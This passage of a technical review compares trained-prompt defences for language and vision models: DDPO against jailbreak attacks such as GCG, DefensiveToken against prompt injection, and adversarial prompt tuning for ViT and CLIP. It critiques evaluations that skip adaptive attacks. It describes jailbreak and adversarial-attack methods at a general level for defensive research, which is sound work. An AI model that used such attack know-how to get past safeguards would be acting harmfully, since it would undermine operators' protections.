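where L_harmful compares the model's output on harmful prompts with a standard refusal, L_benign compares its output on harmless prompts with a helpful answer, and the two λs set their relative weight. The gradient passes back through the frozen upper layers to the network. The training set included just 50 examples of jailbreaks, some made with GCG and some written by people.

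### Five models and nine attacks

Obidov and colleagues tested DDPO on five open chat models with 230 new prompts for each of nine attacks. One attack is a plain harmful request, one uses jailbreaks written by people, and one has a second language model write and revise the prompt. The other six search for strings of tokens, mostly using the model's gradients. Seven of the nine attacks were not used in training, but five of those seven belong to the same family as GCG, which was. Only the plain requests and the prompts written by another model test whether the defence works against a different kind of attack from those used in training.

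To measure over-refusal, the researchers used 500 harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request from a student who "bombed" a test and wants to apologise to the professor. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Each cell below gives the average attack success rate, the share of these harmless prompts answered, and the MMLU score, all in percent:

| Model | No defence | PAT | RPO | DRO | DDPO |
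|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8 / 94 / 65 | 5.7 / 76 / 43 | 2.6 / 71 / 48 | 1.6 / 92 / 47 | 0.8 / 98 / 64 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 59.5 / 91 / 47 | 62.1 / 87 / 32 | 58.0 / 98 / 34 | 40.1 / 95 / 38 | 0.4 / 95 / 46 |
| Vicuna 13B | 35.4 / 91 / 55 | 21.3 / 79 / 41 | 3.0 / 12 / 26 | 16.2 / 85 / 34 | 0.7 / 96 / 54 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.6 / 69 / 50 | 8.7 / 68 / 38 | 3.5 / 70 / 39 | 6.1 / 76 / 34 | 1.4 / 93 / 50 |
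| Openchat 7B | 71.2 / 96 / 61 | 69.3 / 96 / 58 | 71.4 / 89 / 50 | 62.9 / 98 / 46 | 1.0 / 96 / 61 |

DDPO had the lowest attack success rate on every model and lost at most two points on MMLU. A low attack success rate can also come with a large loss of usefulness. With RPO, Vicuna had an attack success rate of 3.0%, but it answered only 12% of the harmless prompts and did about as well on MMLU as random guessing among four options.

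DDPO also corrected some existing over-refusal. Llama 2 answered only 69% of the harmless prompts without a defence and 93% with DDPO. A defence can reduce refusals and resist more attacks if the model already represents the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, as Zheng and colleagues found.

The three older defences did much worse in this comparison than their developers reported. Mo and colleagues found that PAT lowered Llama 2 7B's MMLU score by 0.3 points, but here PAT lowered it by 12. Zhou and colleagues found no loss with RPO on the same model, but here the score fell by 11 points. Zheng and colleagues reported that Openchat with DRO followed 1% of plain harmful commands, whereas here it followed 24%, though the requests came from a wider range of benchmarks.

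Differences in how each group ran the tests may explain some of these results, but such large and consistent losses suggest that the older defences did not work here as their developers intended. Obidov and colleagues conclude that fixed defences are ineffective on models with weak safety training, such as Openchat. But in Zheng and colleagues' tests, a written safety prompt alone reduced the share of harmful commands that Openchat followed from 78% to 1%. The evidence therefore supports DDPO's improvement over the undefended models more strongly than its lead over the other defences.

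### One fixed vector at the same layer

To find out whether the vector needs to depend on the request, Obidov and colleagues trained a single fixed vector with the same data and inserted it at the same layer. The table shows attack success and the share of harmless prompts answered, in percent:

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, fixed vector | Attack success, DDPO | Harmless answered, fixed vector | Harmless answered, DDPO |
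|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8 | 12.3 | 0.8 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 59.5 | 22.9 | 0.4 | 86.8 | 94.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 35.4 | 47.2 | 0.7 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.6 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 70.0 | 93.2 |
| Openchat 7B | 71.2 | 79.3 | 1.0 | 99.0 | 95.6 |

This large difference does not show that fixed prompts in general cannot stop jailbreaks, because DDPO's network has far more trained parameters than the fixed vector. In a model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, the network's two weight matrices have 4,096 × 512 entries each. That is about 4.2 million trained parameters in total, roughly a thousand times as many as the fixed vector's 4,096.

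A single vector at one layer is also much weaker than a full prefix, which has several trained keys and values in every layer. With Llama 2 7B's 32 layers, a 16-position prefix would have 16 × 32 × 2 × 4,096 numbers, or about 4.2 million. Training such a prefix on the same data would be a much fairer comparison. Obidov and colleagues tried five and ten vectors with DDPO and found no consistent benefit, but they did not report the same test for fixed vectors.

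The vector's position probably also puts the fixed version at a disadvantage. In the paper's formulas, the vector comes after the last token of the request. As with DefensiveToken's embeddings when placed at the end of the input, the request's tokens cannot attend to it, and the model predicts the first word of the answer from the vector's position. DDPO's network puts information about the request there. A fixed vector starts out the same for every request, so the remaining layers have to bring in all the information the model needs.

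On three of the five models, attacks succeeded more often with the fixed vector than with no defence. Having too few trained numbers may limit how much a vector can help, but it doesn't explain why training made these models less safe. The vector may have learned mainly to produce helpful answers, since on Openchat the model answered 99% of the harmless prompts. Poor training settings are another possible cause, since a single DefensiveToken also failed at the wrong learning rate. Obidov and colleagues don't report tuning the learning rate separately for the fixed vector.

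Even a perfectly matched comparison would not show what the network contributes. The network receives a hidden state from the layer chosen to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, and the target for every harmful training example is a refusal. It could do well by producing just two kinds of vector, one leading to a refusal and the other to an ordinary answer. In that case, DDPO would be little more than a harmfulness classifier with a built-in refusal. Comparing DDPO with a simple classifier on the same hidden state, combined with a standard refusal, would test this, but the paper does not include that comparison.

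### Attacks made without the defence in place

Obidov and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's weights, but they describe no attack optimised while DDPO's network was running. The attack success rates of about 1% against DDPO therefore appear to come from attacks created without the defence in place. Tang and colleagues likewise describe no attack designed to account for SAPT's classifier and inserted vectors.

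PAT's results give some idea of how much an attacker could gain by accounting for the defense. Over four automated attacks on Vicuna 7B, average success was about 2% when the attacker ignored the prefix and 25% when the attacker accounted for it. On Llama 2 7B, the averages were 1% and 12%. These differences don't transfer directly to DDPO, whose vector changes with the request.

DDPO should be fairly easy to test properly. Gradients pass through its small network as well as the rest of the model, so a researcher can run GCG on the complete system. Attacks that use a second language model need only the system's replies. DDPO computes its vector once, before the answer begins, so the tests should include long conversations and requests whose harmful purpose emerges gradually. SAPT can still react at a later check, but its classifier and four vectors would also need adaptive tests.

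## Trained prompts in image and image-text transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, and a small layer, the patch embedding, turns each patch into a vector. The layers above work as they do in a language model, so trained prompts can again enter at the input only or, as deep prompts, in every layer.

Researchers can test these defences more strictly on images than on text. Colour values, unlike words, can change slightly, so an attack can follow the gradient on the real input. The permitted changes can also be defined exactly. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by at most four steps. Different research groups can use the same budget and the same attacks. One common choice is AutoAttack, which combines three gradient-based attacks with a fourth that needs only the model's outputs. When an attack on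 text fails, the reason may be a poor search over words, but a poor search is a much less likely explanation when an attack on images fails.

### Prompts that only seemed robust

Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024), in *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, began by applying existing kinds of adversarial training to prompts. Their main model was ViT-B, which has 12 layers and 86 million weights, and their main dataset was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One of the training methods, TRADES, also penalises differences between the model's predictions for clean and altered images. These are the accuracies in percent:

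| Prompt and training | Clean | One-step attack, prompt left out | PGD, prompt left out | PGD, prompt included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input only, standard | 93.2 | 78.9 | 87.6 | 1.2 |
| Deep, standard | 94.8 | 82.5 | 90.3 | 3.0 |
| Input only, TRADES | 89.8 | 79.7 | 84.9 | 1.0 |
| Deep, TRADES | 92.6 | 85.9 | 89.7 | 3.2 |

The defended models looked almost immune to the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack described earlier when the attack's calculations left out the prompt, but they failed on nearly every image when the calculations included it.

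Eskandar and colleagues attribute the false result to masked gradients, meaning that the gradient does not lead the attack to changes that raise the loss. Suppose a classifier rounds an image's brightness x to the nearest tenth and answers "cat" if the result is above 0.45. An image with x = 0.46 rounds to 0.5, so the answer is "cat". Very small changes to x leave the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it never changes the image. The classifier is still fragile, because lowering x to 0.44 would change the answer.

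In every row of the table, PGD did less damage than the one-step attack, which is a warning sign because PGD takes ten steps and should do at least as much. The extra steps along the gradient evidently took the attack in the wrong direction.

However, this case differs from the rounding example, because the defended model's own gradient worked very well once the attack included the prompt. The failed attacks had used the gradient of the frozen model without its prompt. Suppose the frozen model's score for the right label is 2a − b, where a and b are two colour values. An attacker who can change each value by 0.1 lowers a and raises b, which cuts the score by 0.3. If the score with the prompt is 2b − a, the same change raises it by 0.3, so the defence appears to work. An attacker who includes the prompt raises a and lowers b instead, which cuts the score by 0.3. The mistake therefore resembles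 the static test of Yang and Liu's correction more than true gradient masking.

Results from two black-box attacks support this reading. The first attack uses other, ordinarily trained models to create altered images, then tests them on the defended model. Deep prompts with standard adversarial training kept 66.6% accuracy against it. The second attack, RayS, repeatedly queries the defended model without using gradients, and it reduced the accuracy of the same prompts to 5.1%.

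### Putting the prompt inside the attack

The new training method, ADAPT, runs PGD on the whole system with the current prompt P in place. If x is the clean image and x′ the altered one, the loss is

L(f(P, x), y) + λ L_adv

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image, and λ weights the second. L_adv is either the ordinary loss on x′ or the KL divergence between the predictions for x′ and x. Each step then updates the prompt, the patch embedding and the final classifier. Including the prompt makes the method consistent with Mądry and colleagues' min-max formula.

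These are the results on CIFAR-10, in percent, with every attack aimed at the complete model:

| Training | Weights trained | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep prompt, standard adversarial | 0.82 million | 94.8 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Deep prompt, ADAPT with ordinary loss | 0.82 million | 79.1 | 38.3 | 19.9 |
| Deep prompt, ADAPT with KL divergence | 0.82 million | 68.4 | 40.2 | 18.1 |
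| Full fine-tuning, standard adversarial | 86 million | 82.4 | 53.4 | 34.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, TRADES | 86 million | 84.0 | 54.2 | 36.5 |

Eskandar and colleagues' main result is about 40% robust accuracy under PGD from training about 1% of the weights. Under AutoAttack, accuracy falls to 18–20%, a little over half of what full fine-tuning achieves. On CIFAR-100, the gap under AutoAttack is smaller, at 7.9% against 10.0% for full fine-tuning, but both figures are poor.

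The AutoAttack results also need some caution, because prompts trained with another method, MART, scored 12.1% under PGD but 15.3% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is the stronger suite and should lower accuracy at least as much as PGD, so the two tests may have used different settings. Results under the RayS attack give some independent support for ADAPT, which kept 43.1% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for full fine-tuning.

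Prompting deeper layers improved robustness even when the total number of trained vectors was held constant. Eskandar and colleagues spread 96 vectors over the first one, two, four, six or eight layers, or over all twelve. Robust accuracy under PGD was 18.3% with all 96 at the input, 24.8% with 24 in each of the first four layers and 25.2% with eight in every layer, so using four layers gave most of the gain. They suggest that an input-only prompt only gives the same fragile network a different input, whereas a deep prompt changes how the network extracts features.

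ADAPT's best results come from training the patch embedding along with the prompt. The patch embedding is part of the pretrained model, so the transformer is not fully frozen. With the patch embedding frozen, a deep prompt reached 26.8% under PGD, compared with 38.3% when it was trained. Even an input-only prompt reached 29.4% with a trained patch embedding. The patch embedding is the first layer to process the attacker's changes, which may be why training it helps so much.

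ADAPT's lesson applies directly to *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025). The paper adds ten vectors, or tokens, to DINOv2, an image model from Meta, and trains them to keep its features the same on clean images and to restore the clean features on altered ones. For the largest model, accuracy under attack rose from 0.3% to 63.1%. But the attacks used in training and in the main tests did not take the tokens into account, because the paper assumes that the owner keeps them secret. Eskandar and colleagues' prompts scored 85–90% on the same sort of test, then fell to 1–3% when the attacks took the prompts into account. The 63.1% is therefore a measure of robustness while the tokens stay secret, and gives little evidence of robustness against an attacker who obtains them.

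### Which prompts to train in CLIP

CLIP has one transformer for images and another for text. To classify a photograph, a program writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and compares the caption's embedding t_c with the image's embedding z:

p(c | x) = exp(cos(z, t_c) / τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(z, t_k) / τ)

Here cos is cosine similarity and τ is a small constant. If τ is 0.01 and the similarities are 0.30 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cat", the probability of "dog" is 99.3%. An attack that swaps the two similarities gives "cat" that probability instead. In tests reported in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), undefended CLIP had a robust accuracy of 0% on every dataset.

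A defender can train prompts for the text, the image, or both. If both are trained, the two sets of prompts can be independent or linked. Text prompts replace the words "a photo of a" with trained vectors. APT trains these vectors on the min-max objective, with an attack that alters only the image.

A trained text prompt defends against altered images by moving only the caption embeddings, which set the boundaries between classes. The image's embedding stays where the attacker put it. If the attack has pushed a dog's embedding in among those of clean cat pictures, no caption can separate them. Most work on text prompts therefore starts from an adversarially trained image encoder, often one trained with a method named TeCoA. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists this dependence among its method's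 limitations. Training the prompt takes little compute, but making the encoder robust takes much more, whether through full fine-tuning or by training LoRA matrices or a sparse selection of its weights.

Zhao and colleagues train several text prompts, which a small network weights according to the image. Several short prompts worked better than one long prompt with the same number of trained values. Averaged over 11 datasets with a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 9.5% with hand-written captions, 19.6% with APT and 21.2% with the mixture. The mixture adds little compared with the gain from replacing hand-written captions with any adversarially trained prompt.

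Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, train both kinds of prompt in a method named FAP. It adds two vectors to each of the first nine layers of both transformers, and computes the text vectors from the image vectors. The loss is

L_clean + λ (cos(z, z′) + 1) · KL

where z and z′ are the embeddings of the clean and altered image, and KL compares the class probabilities for the two. The KL term rewards giving both images the same label. The factor before it rewards moving their embeddings apart, which looks perverse. Zhou and colleagues explain that training can otherwise lower the loss by making the attacks themselves feeble, so that the model learns from alterations that hardly matter. Adding the factor raised robust accuracy from 37.7% to 39.2% on classes seen in training and from 21.2% to 23.7% on new ones.

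On some datasets, training failed when the image vectors were derived from the text vectors, because the model learned to give every image the same probabilities, which makes the KL term zero. Deriving the text vectors from the image vectors instead prevented this.

FAP's robust accuracy depends heavily on the starting encoder. Zhou and colleagues used ordinary CLIP and reported 38.1% on seen classes and 21.9% on new ones, with a budget of 1/255. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, ran FAP with the same budget on an adversarially trained encoder of the same size and got 57.3% and 43.3%.

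### Why robustness may not reach new classes

CLIP is attractive mainly because it can classify things it never saw labelled, since a new class needs only a new caption. Chen and colleagues found that adversarial prompt training can damage this ability. As training with APT continued, the loss under attack stayed stable for classes in the training set but rose for other classes.

They explain this with a small example. Each image has two features: the first reflects meaning and the second is a shortcut. Positive examples of the seen classes lie at (1.5, 3) and negative ones at (−1.5, −3). For new classes the shortcut has the opposite sign, so positive examples lie at (1.5, −3). A classifier that adds the first feature to twice the second gives a seen positive example a score of 7.5, and an attacker has to move that example 3.4 units to reach the boundary. If the classifier used only the first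 feature, 1.5 units would be enough. Adversarial training favours the shortcut because using it forces the attacker to move the example further. But the same classifier gives a new positive example a score of −4.5, so it misclassifies that example even without an attack.

Chen and colleagues named their remedy ADAPT too, though it has no connection with Eskandar and colleagues' method; "the decoy method" avoids confusion. It trains a target prompt alongside several decoy prompts. The decoys learn to classify altered images while moving away from the meaning of the hand-written captions, so they should pick up shortcuts. The target prompt has to classify the same images, stay close to the hand-written captions and keep its average text embedding at right angles to a decoy's. The operator keeps only the target prompt. These are averages over 11 datasets for an adversarially trained encoder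 and a budget of 4/255, in percent:

| Prompts | Seen, clean | Seen, under PGD | New, clean | New, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 44.5 | 14.6 | 42.2 | 16.1 |
| APT (text) | 58.6 | 27.4 | 30.1 | 11.0 |
| Decoy method (text) | 60.0 | 27.5 | 39.0 | 15.7 |
| FAP (image and text) | 58.0 | 28.0 | 39.8 | 16.2 |
| Decoy method (image and text) | 56.8 | 28.5 | 41.4 | 17.8 |

On seen classes, all four trained versions nearly double robust accuracy. On new classes, APT does worse than no training, and the decoy method recovers most of the loss. Only the decoy method's image-and-text version clearly beats hand-written captions, by 1.6 points. The decoys influence the target prompt only through the right-angle condition, and dropping it lowered the text version's robust accuracy on new classes to 13.2%. Staying close to the hand-written captions thus accounts for nearly half of the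 improvement over APT.

The encoder again mattered more than the prompt. With a bigger adversarially trained CLIP, hand-written captions reached 40.0% on new classes under the same budget, and the best trained prompts reached 40.8%. With a different robust encoder of the original size, trained prompts helped more, raising the result from 21.0% to 25.7%.

Chen and colleagues also built an adaptive attack that uses the decoys to choose which wrong labels to aim for. It lowered the text version's robust accuracy from 27.5% to 23.6% on seen classes and from 15.7% to 13.7% on new ones. These losses are much smaller than the collapse that Eskandar and colleagues exposed, which makes these modest figures more credible than some higher ones.

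Two of the higher figures come from 2026. *TAME*, which tunes its prompts separately for each test image, reports 49.1% and 54.1% under AutoAttack for two sizes of CLIP. Its threat model assumes that the attacker alters the image before inference, and thus before this tuning, so the attack need not account for the prompts used in the final classification. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* reports 68.9% on photographs of pets with an attack budget of 4/255, after training at only 1/255. The methods in Chen and colleagues' comparison reached at most 33.0% on the same dataset. The Closed-Loop evaluation used two gradient-based attacks but omitted AutoAttack's black-box attack, the natural check for masked gradients.

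### A certified radius from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids the question of whether an attack was strong enough. Instead of classifying an image once, the program adds random noise to many copies, classifies each and returns the most common label. The noise for each colour value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has probability at least p_A and every other label at most p_B, no change shorter than

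R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. R is the certified radius, and it limits the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of squares over all colour values.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.7 and p_B = 0.3, the radius is 0.26. If the classifier votes more consistently and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.64. An ordinary pretrained model has seen few noisy images, so its votes scatter and the radius is small or the label wrong. Fu and Wang (2024), in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, therefore train a small part of a frozen vision transformer to classify noisy images. They use ordinary training with no attack in the loop, which makes it much simpler than ADAPT. They tried deep prompts with 100 vectors per layer, LoRA and adapters. These are their certified accuracies with σ = 0.5, in percent:

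| Trained part | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Deep prompts | 93.4 | 38.7 |
| LoRA | 97.4 | 61.1 |
| Adapters | 92.6 | 24.1 |
| Whole model | 88.8 | 62.4 |

On CIFAR-10, all three small parts did better than full fine-tuning. On ImageNet, which has larger images and a thousand classes, prompts did much worse than LoRA.

Fu and Wang also state that their method certifies over 98% accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than 20 points above the best earlier method that removes noise before classifying. That margin is unreliable because it appears to compare two different quantities. The earlier figures are shares of images certified at a given radius, while theirs vary with the noise level and seem to be for a radius of zero, which permits the attacker no change. In their plots against the radius, the small trained parts still do better on CIFAR-10.

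For a particular image, the certificate covers every attack within the radius, including one by an attacker who knows the prompts, and masked gradients cannot inflate it. It holds with high confidence rather than certainty, because the program estimates p_A and p_B from a sample of noisy copies. It guarantees that the label will stay the same, but the label may still be wrong. It applies only to the vote, so an operator who classifies the image once to save time loses the guarantee.

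The radius is also small in practice. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Changing each by 1/255 gives a change of length 0.22, which is within a radius of 0.64, but changing each by 4/255 gives 0.87, which is outside it. For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the same 4/255 change has a length of about 6.1. Rotating the image or sticking a printed patch on the object usually changes the image by far more than the radius, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

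## Parameter count, storage and serving beside adapters and full fine-tuning

The defences described so far train from a few vectors to tens of millions of weights, and some alternatives retrain the whole model. A trained prompt takes up by far the least storage, but for a single defence the saving rarely matters much, and a small file doesn't mean that training took little compute. The more practical advantage is that an operator can use a prompt for one request and leave it out of the next, although current serving software can switch LoRA adapters between requests in much the same way.

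### Counting the trained numbers

Let L be the number of layers, d the length of a hidden state, and k the combined length of the keys that one layer computes for one position. The values have the same combined length. In many older models, k equals d. Llama 3 8B has L = 32 and d = 4,096 but k = 1,024, because each group of four attention heads shares one set of keys and values.

A soft prompt of n vectors of width d has nd parameters. A prefix of length n has a key and a value of width k at each position in each of the L layers, for a total of 2Lnk parameters. For each frozen d × k matrix it adapts, LoRA trains two thin matrices whose short side is the rank r, for r(d + k) parameters in total. An adapter with a middle layer of width b has two matrices of db entries each and d + b biases, for a total of 2db + d + b.

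The table gives these values for Llama 3 8B. The last column is calculated at two bytes per number, the usual precision for running such a model.

| Method | Formula | Trained numbers | Share of the model | File size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, 5 vectors | nd | 20,480 | 0.0003% | 41 KB |
| Prefix, 10 positions | 2Lnk | 655,360 | 0.008% | 1.3 MB |
| LoRA, rank 64, query and value matrices | Lr[(d + d) + (d + k)] | 27.3 million | 0.34% | 55 MB |
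| Two adapters per layer, width 64 | 2L(2db + d + b) | 33.8 million | 0.42% | 68 MB |
| Full fine-tuning | every weight | 8 billion | 100% | 16 GB |

The first and third rows use Chen and colleagues' settings for DefensiveToken and the LoRA methods they compared it with. Other settings can change the order of the methods by size. LoRA of rank 1 on the same matrices would train about 426,000 numbers, fewer than the ten-position prefix, while a prefix of 416 positions would train exactly as many as the LoRA in the table. DDPO's network has about 4.2 million weights, which puts it between the ten-position prefix and the table's LoRA.

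For GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and k = 1,024, the prefix formula gives 2 × 24 × 10 × 1,024 = 491,520 numbers for a ten-position prefix. At four bytes each, that is just under 2 MB, which matches the file size that Yang and Liu report. Their full copy of the model takes 725 MB, about 370 times as much. GPT-2 medium has about 345 million weights, about 700 times as many as the prefix. The two ratios differ because the full copy seems to use two bytes per weight and the prefix four.

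Liu and colleagues give the size of a deep prompt as 0.1% to 3% of the model, far more than the 0.008% in the table. Their models were mostly smaller, and some of their prompts were longer. For BERT-large, 20 positions are 0.3% of the weights and 100 positions are 1.5%. The share falls in larger models because the main weight matrices grow with the square of d, while a prefix grows only with k. Sharing keys and values between heads reduces the share further. In Llama 2 7B, where k is 4,096, a prefix has four times as many trained numbers as one of the same length in Llama 3 8B. The smaller prefix takes less storage, but it also leaves fewer numbers for training to adjust.

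For an operator with one defence, the difference between a 41 KB soft prompt and a 55 MB LoRA adapter hardly matters next to a 16 GB model. It starts to matter with many defences. A hundred of them, say one for each of a hundred applications, would take 4 MB as soft prompts, 5.5 GB as LoRA adapters and 1.6 TB as full copies of the model. Storage is therefore a strong reason to avoid full copies, but preferring prompts to LoRA needs some other reason.

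### A small file can still take long to train

Full fine-tuning needs a lot of memory because the training program must store gradients and optimiser states for every weight, as Liu and colleagues point out. The common Adam optimiser keeps two running averages per weight. With two-byte weights and gradients and four-byte averages, Llama 3 8B needs 16 GB for the weights, 16 GB for the gradients and 64 GB for the averages. With a frozen model, only the trained part needs gradients and averages. These take about 0.3 GB for the LoRA in the table and 0.2 MB for the five vectors. The 16 GB of frozen weights must still be in memory, along with the hidden states that the backward pass uses.

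Training DefensiveToken reduces computing time much less than it reduces the number of trained parameters, because the gradient must still pass back through the frozen layers. Full fine-tuning takes roughly one unit of arithmetic for the forward pass and two for the backward pass, one to pass the gradient down through the layers and one to compute the gradient of the weights. Freezing the model removes only the last of these, about a third of the total. Chen and colleagues did not focus on reducing this cost, because they regard the companies that provide models as generally wealthy.

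A prompt may also need many more passes over the data than full fine-tuning. On SST-2, Yang and Liu trained their ordinary prefix for 100 passes and the full model for nine. By the rough count above, the prefix took about seven times as much arithmetic to produce a file a few hundred times smaller. In adversarial training, the prefix took 100 passes and the full model three. Stopping the adversarial prefix after 20 passes left robust accuracy under PWWS about the same (32.0% against 30.5%) but lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 89.5%. Yang and Liu describe this as a trade-off between space and time, and suggest that having so few trained parameters makes the optimisation harder.

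### The cost of each request

While a model writes an answer, the server keeps the keys and values of all earlier positions in memory so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. In Llama 3 8B, this cache takes 2 × 32 × 1,024 = 65,536 numbers per position, or 131 KB. A prefix of ten positions takes 1.3 MB of cache, the same as its file. Five soft-prompt vectors take 0.66 MB, which is 16 times their file, because the cache holds the keys and values that all 32 layers compute from them.

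In a model that masks later positions, these keys and values are the same for every request, so a server can keep one copy and share it. This technique is called prefix caching and is unrelated to prefix-tuning. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, lists prefix caching as a working feature.

The added positions also take computation, since every later token attends to them in every layer. Five positions in Llama 3 8B add about 1.3 million multiplications per token, compared with about 7 billion for the layers' weight matrices. An unmerged LoRA adds 27 million and the adapters in the table about 34 million. Each of these is less than 0.5% of the weight matrices' total, but the real slowdown can be larger because graphics processors handle many small operations less efficiently than a few large ones. Adapters also add delay because the next step in the layer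 can't start until they finish.

The model also has to process a soft prompt to compute its keys and values. Without prefix caching, the server repeats this for every request, using about 35 billion multiplications for five vectors. An unmerged LoRA adds that many only after about 1,300 tokens, so on short requests an uncached soft prompt can require more computation, even though it has the smallest file. A key-value prefix avoids this step because training has already produced the keys and values.

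LoRA adds no computation to a request once it is merged into the weights, but the merged model then applies the defence to every request. An operator who also wants the original behaviour has to run a second 16 GB model or keep the LoRA separate. An adapter can't be merged this way because it contains a nonlinear function.

Correcting the prefix at test time takes far more computation than any of these, since it runs gradient steps on every batch. It also needs more storage. Yang and Liu corrected only the three lowest layers of GPT-2 medium, but the projection matrices for those layers take 12 MB, six times as much as the prefix.

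### Defended and undefended requests in one batch

Servers process requests in batches to use the hardware efficiently. Suppose a batch contains a question about cooking and a request to summarise a web page. The web page might contain an injection, so the operator wants DefensiveToken on that request only. The five vectors make that request five positions longer, but requests in a batch differ in length anyway. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron*, a guide to running vLLM on Amazon's chips, confirms that the batching logic stays the same. The server only has to mark which positions hold ordinary tokens and which hold supplied vectors. Prefixes can also differ between requests in a batch, which Li and colleagues' survey lists as a strength of prefix-tuning.

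Current software also offers this flexibility with LoRA, although Chen and colleagues present it as an advantage over LoRA, which they say has to be merged to form a new model. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, a request can name a LoRA as if it were a separate model, and the server runs it in parallel with requests to the base model. The frozen matrices process the whole batch, and the small correction BAx applies only to the requests that name that LoRA. NVIDIA documents the same kind of selection by name for its Dynamo serving software.

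Chen and colleagues recognise elsewhere in their paper that an unmerged LoRA is the closest alternative. Their remaining argument, that a prompt needs no changes to the provider's infrastructure, is stronger. The provider can add the five vectors to the model's embedding table as new special tokens, which the server then treats like any other tokens.

Prompts also have an advantage in vLLM, which allows only one LoRA per request. An operator who already uses a LoRA to adapt the model to legal documents, for example, can't add a second as a defence. The operator could train a single LoRA for both purposes, or combine the legal LoRA with a soft prompt. Adding the prompt is easy, but its protection would need to be tested again because it was trained on the model without the legal LoRA.

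Choosing the defence per request is less convenient in long conversations. The vectors affect the keys and values of everything after them, so an operator who adds them to the start of a conversation already under way has to process the whole conversation again. An AI agent may begin with only trusted text and open a web page ten steps later, so the operator has to decide at the beginning whether that might happen.

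Optional use also reduces the benefit of prefix caching. Suppose an application starts every request with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions. The keys and values for those tokens take about 262 MB, and they differ depending on whether the defensive vectors come first. A server that handles requests with and without the vectors has to cache both versions. The LoRA in the table causes the same duplication, since it changes the value matrices directly.

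### What serving software accepts

Most commercial APIs accept text and images but not embeddings, so customers can't add a soft prompt to the model. They can't train one either, because training needs gradients through the weights. The provider has to do both. Chen and colleagues propose that the provider release the trained tokens along with the model and let each developer decide when to use them.

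People who run open models themselves can send vectors instead of text through either of two interfaces described in vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*. The completions interface puts the vectors before any text in the same request. This suits DefensiveToken, whose vectors come before the marker that opens the sequence, but the developer has to write out the model's chat format by hand. The chat interface adds the format automatically but accepts vectors only inside a message. That is too late in the sequence for DefensiveToken, though it would suit LTBD's four vectors, which mark where the instruction and the data begin and end.

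Both interfaces expect one vector of hidden-state length for each position. A soft prompt at the input has this shape, but a key-value prefix, with separate numbers for every layer, does not. vLLM used to have a separate feature for trained prompts, called prompt adapters. vLLM Ascend's *Feature Support*, the feature list for a version that runs on Huawei's chips, marks it as deprecated by vLLM, with no plan to support it. Serving prefix-tuning or P-tuning v2 with vLLM would probably require modifying vLLM, as would serving DDPO, which inserts its vector partway up the model, or SAPT, which inserts vectors partway through an answer.

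Support for vectors at the input looks more secure. The release notes for *v0.29.0*, from September 2026, list it as supported in the new component that now runs all models by default. Other software is behind. According to NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, the company's packaged serving software, NIM, accepts embeddings only when it runs on vLLM, not on TRT-LLM or SGLang.

NIM's guide also describes a proxy that takes ordinary text from the user, converts it to embeddings and forwards them to the model. The proxy could add defensive vectors before forwarding, but it would have to convert the whole input, since NIM doesn't allow text and embeddings in the same request. NIM may then report the input length as zero tokens, so an operator who bills or limits users by reported length would need another way to count tokens.

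Letting users send their own vectors carries a security risk. vLLM leaves the feature off by default, and its documentation advises operators to enable it only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server. NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* describes a worse flaw, made public in November 2025, in which a malicious file of embeddings could corrupt the server's memory, crash it and potentially run the attacker's code. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.2 and was fixed in 0.11.1. LoRA carries a similar risk, and vLLM advises against loading new LoRAs into a running server outside an isolated and fully trusted environment.

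An operator deploying a defence can avoid both risks by accepting only text from users and either loading the LoRA when the server starts or storing the defensive vectors in the embedding table.

### When the model changes

Developers replace their models often, and a prompt trained for one model may not fit the next. Prompt vectors for Llama 3 8B have 4,096 numbers each, while those for Qwen2.5 7B have 3,584. Chen and colleagues trained separate embeddings for each of their four models, including Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which have the same dimensions.

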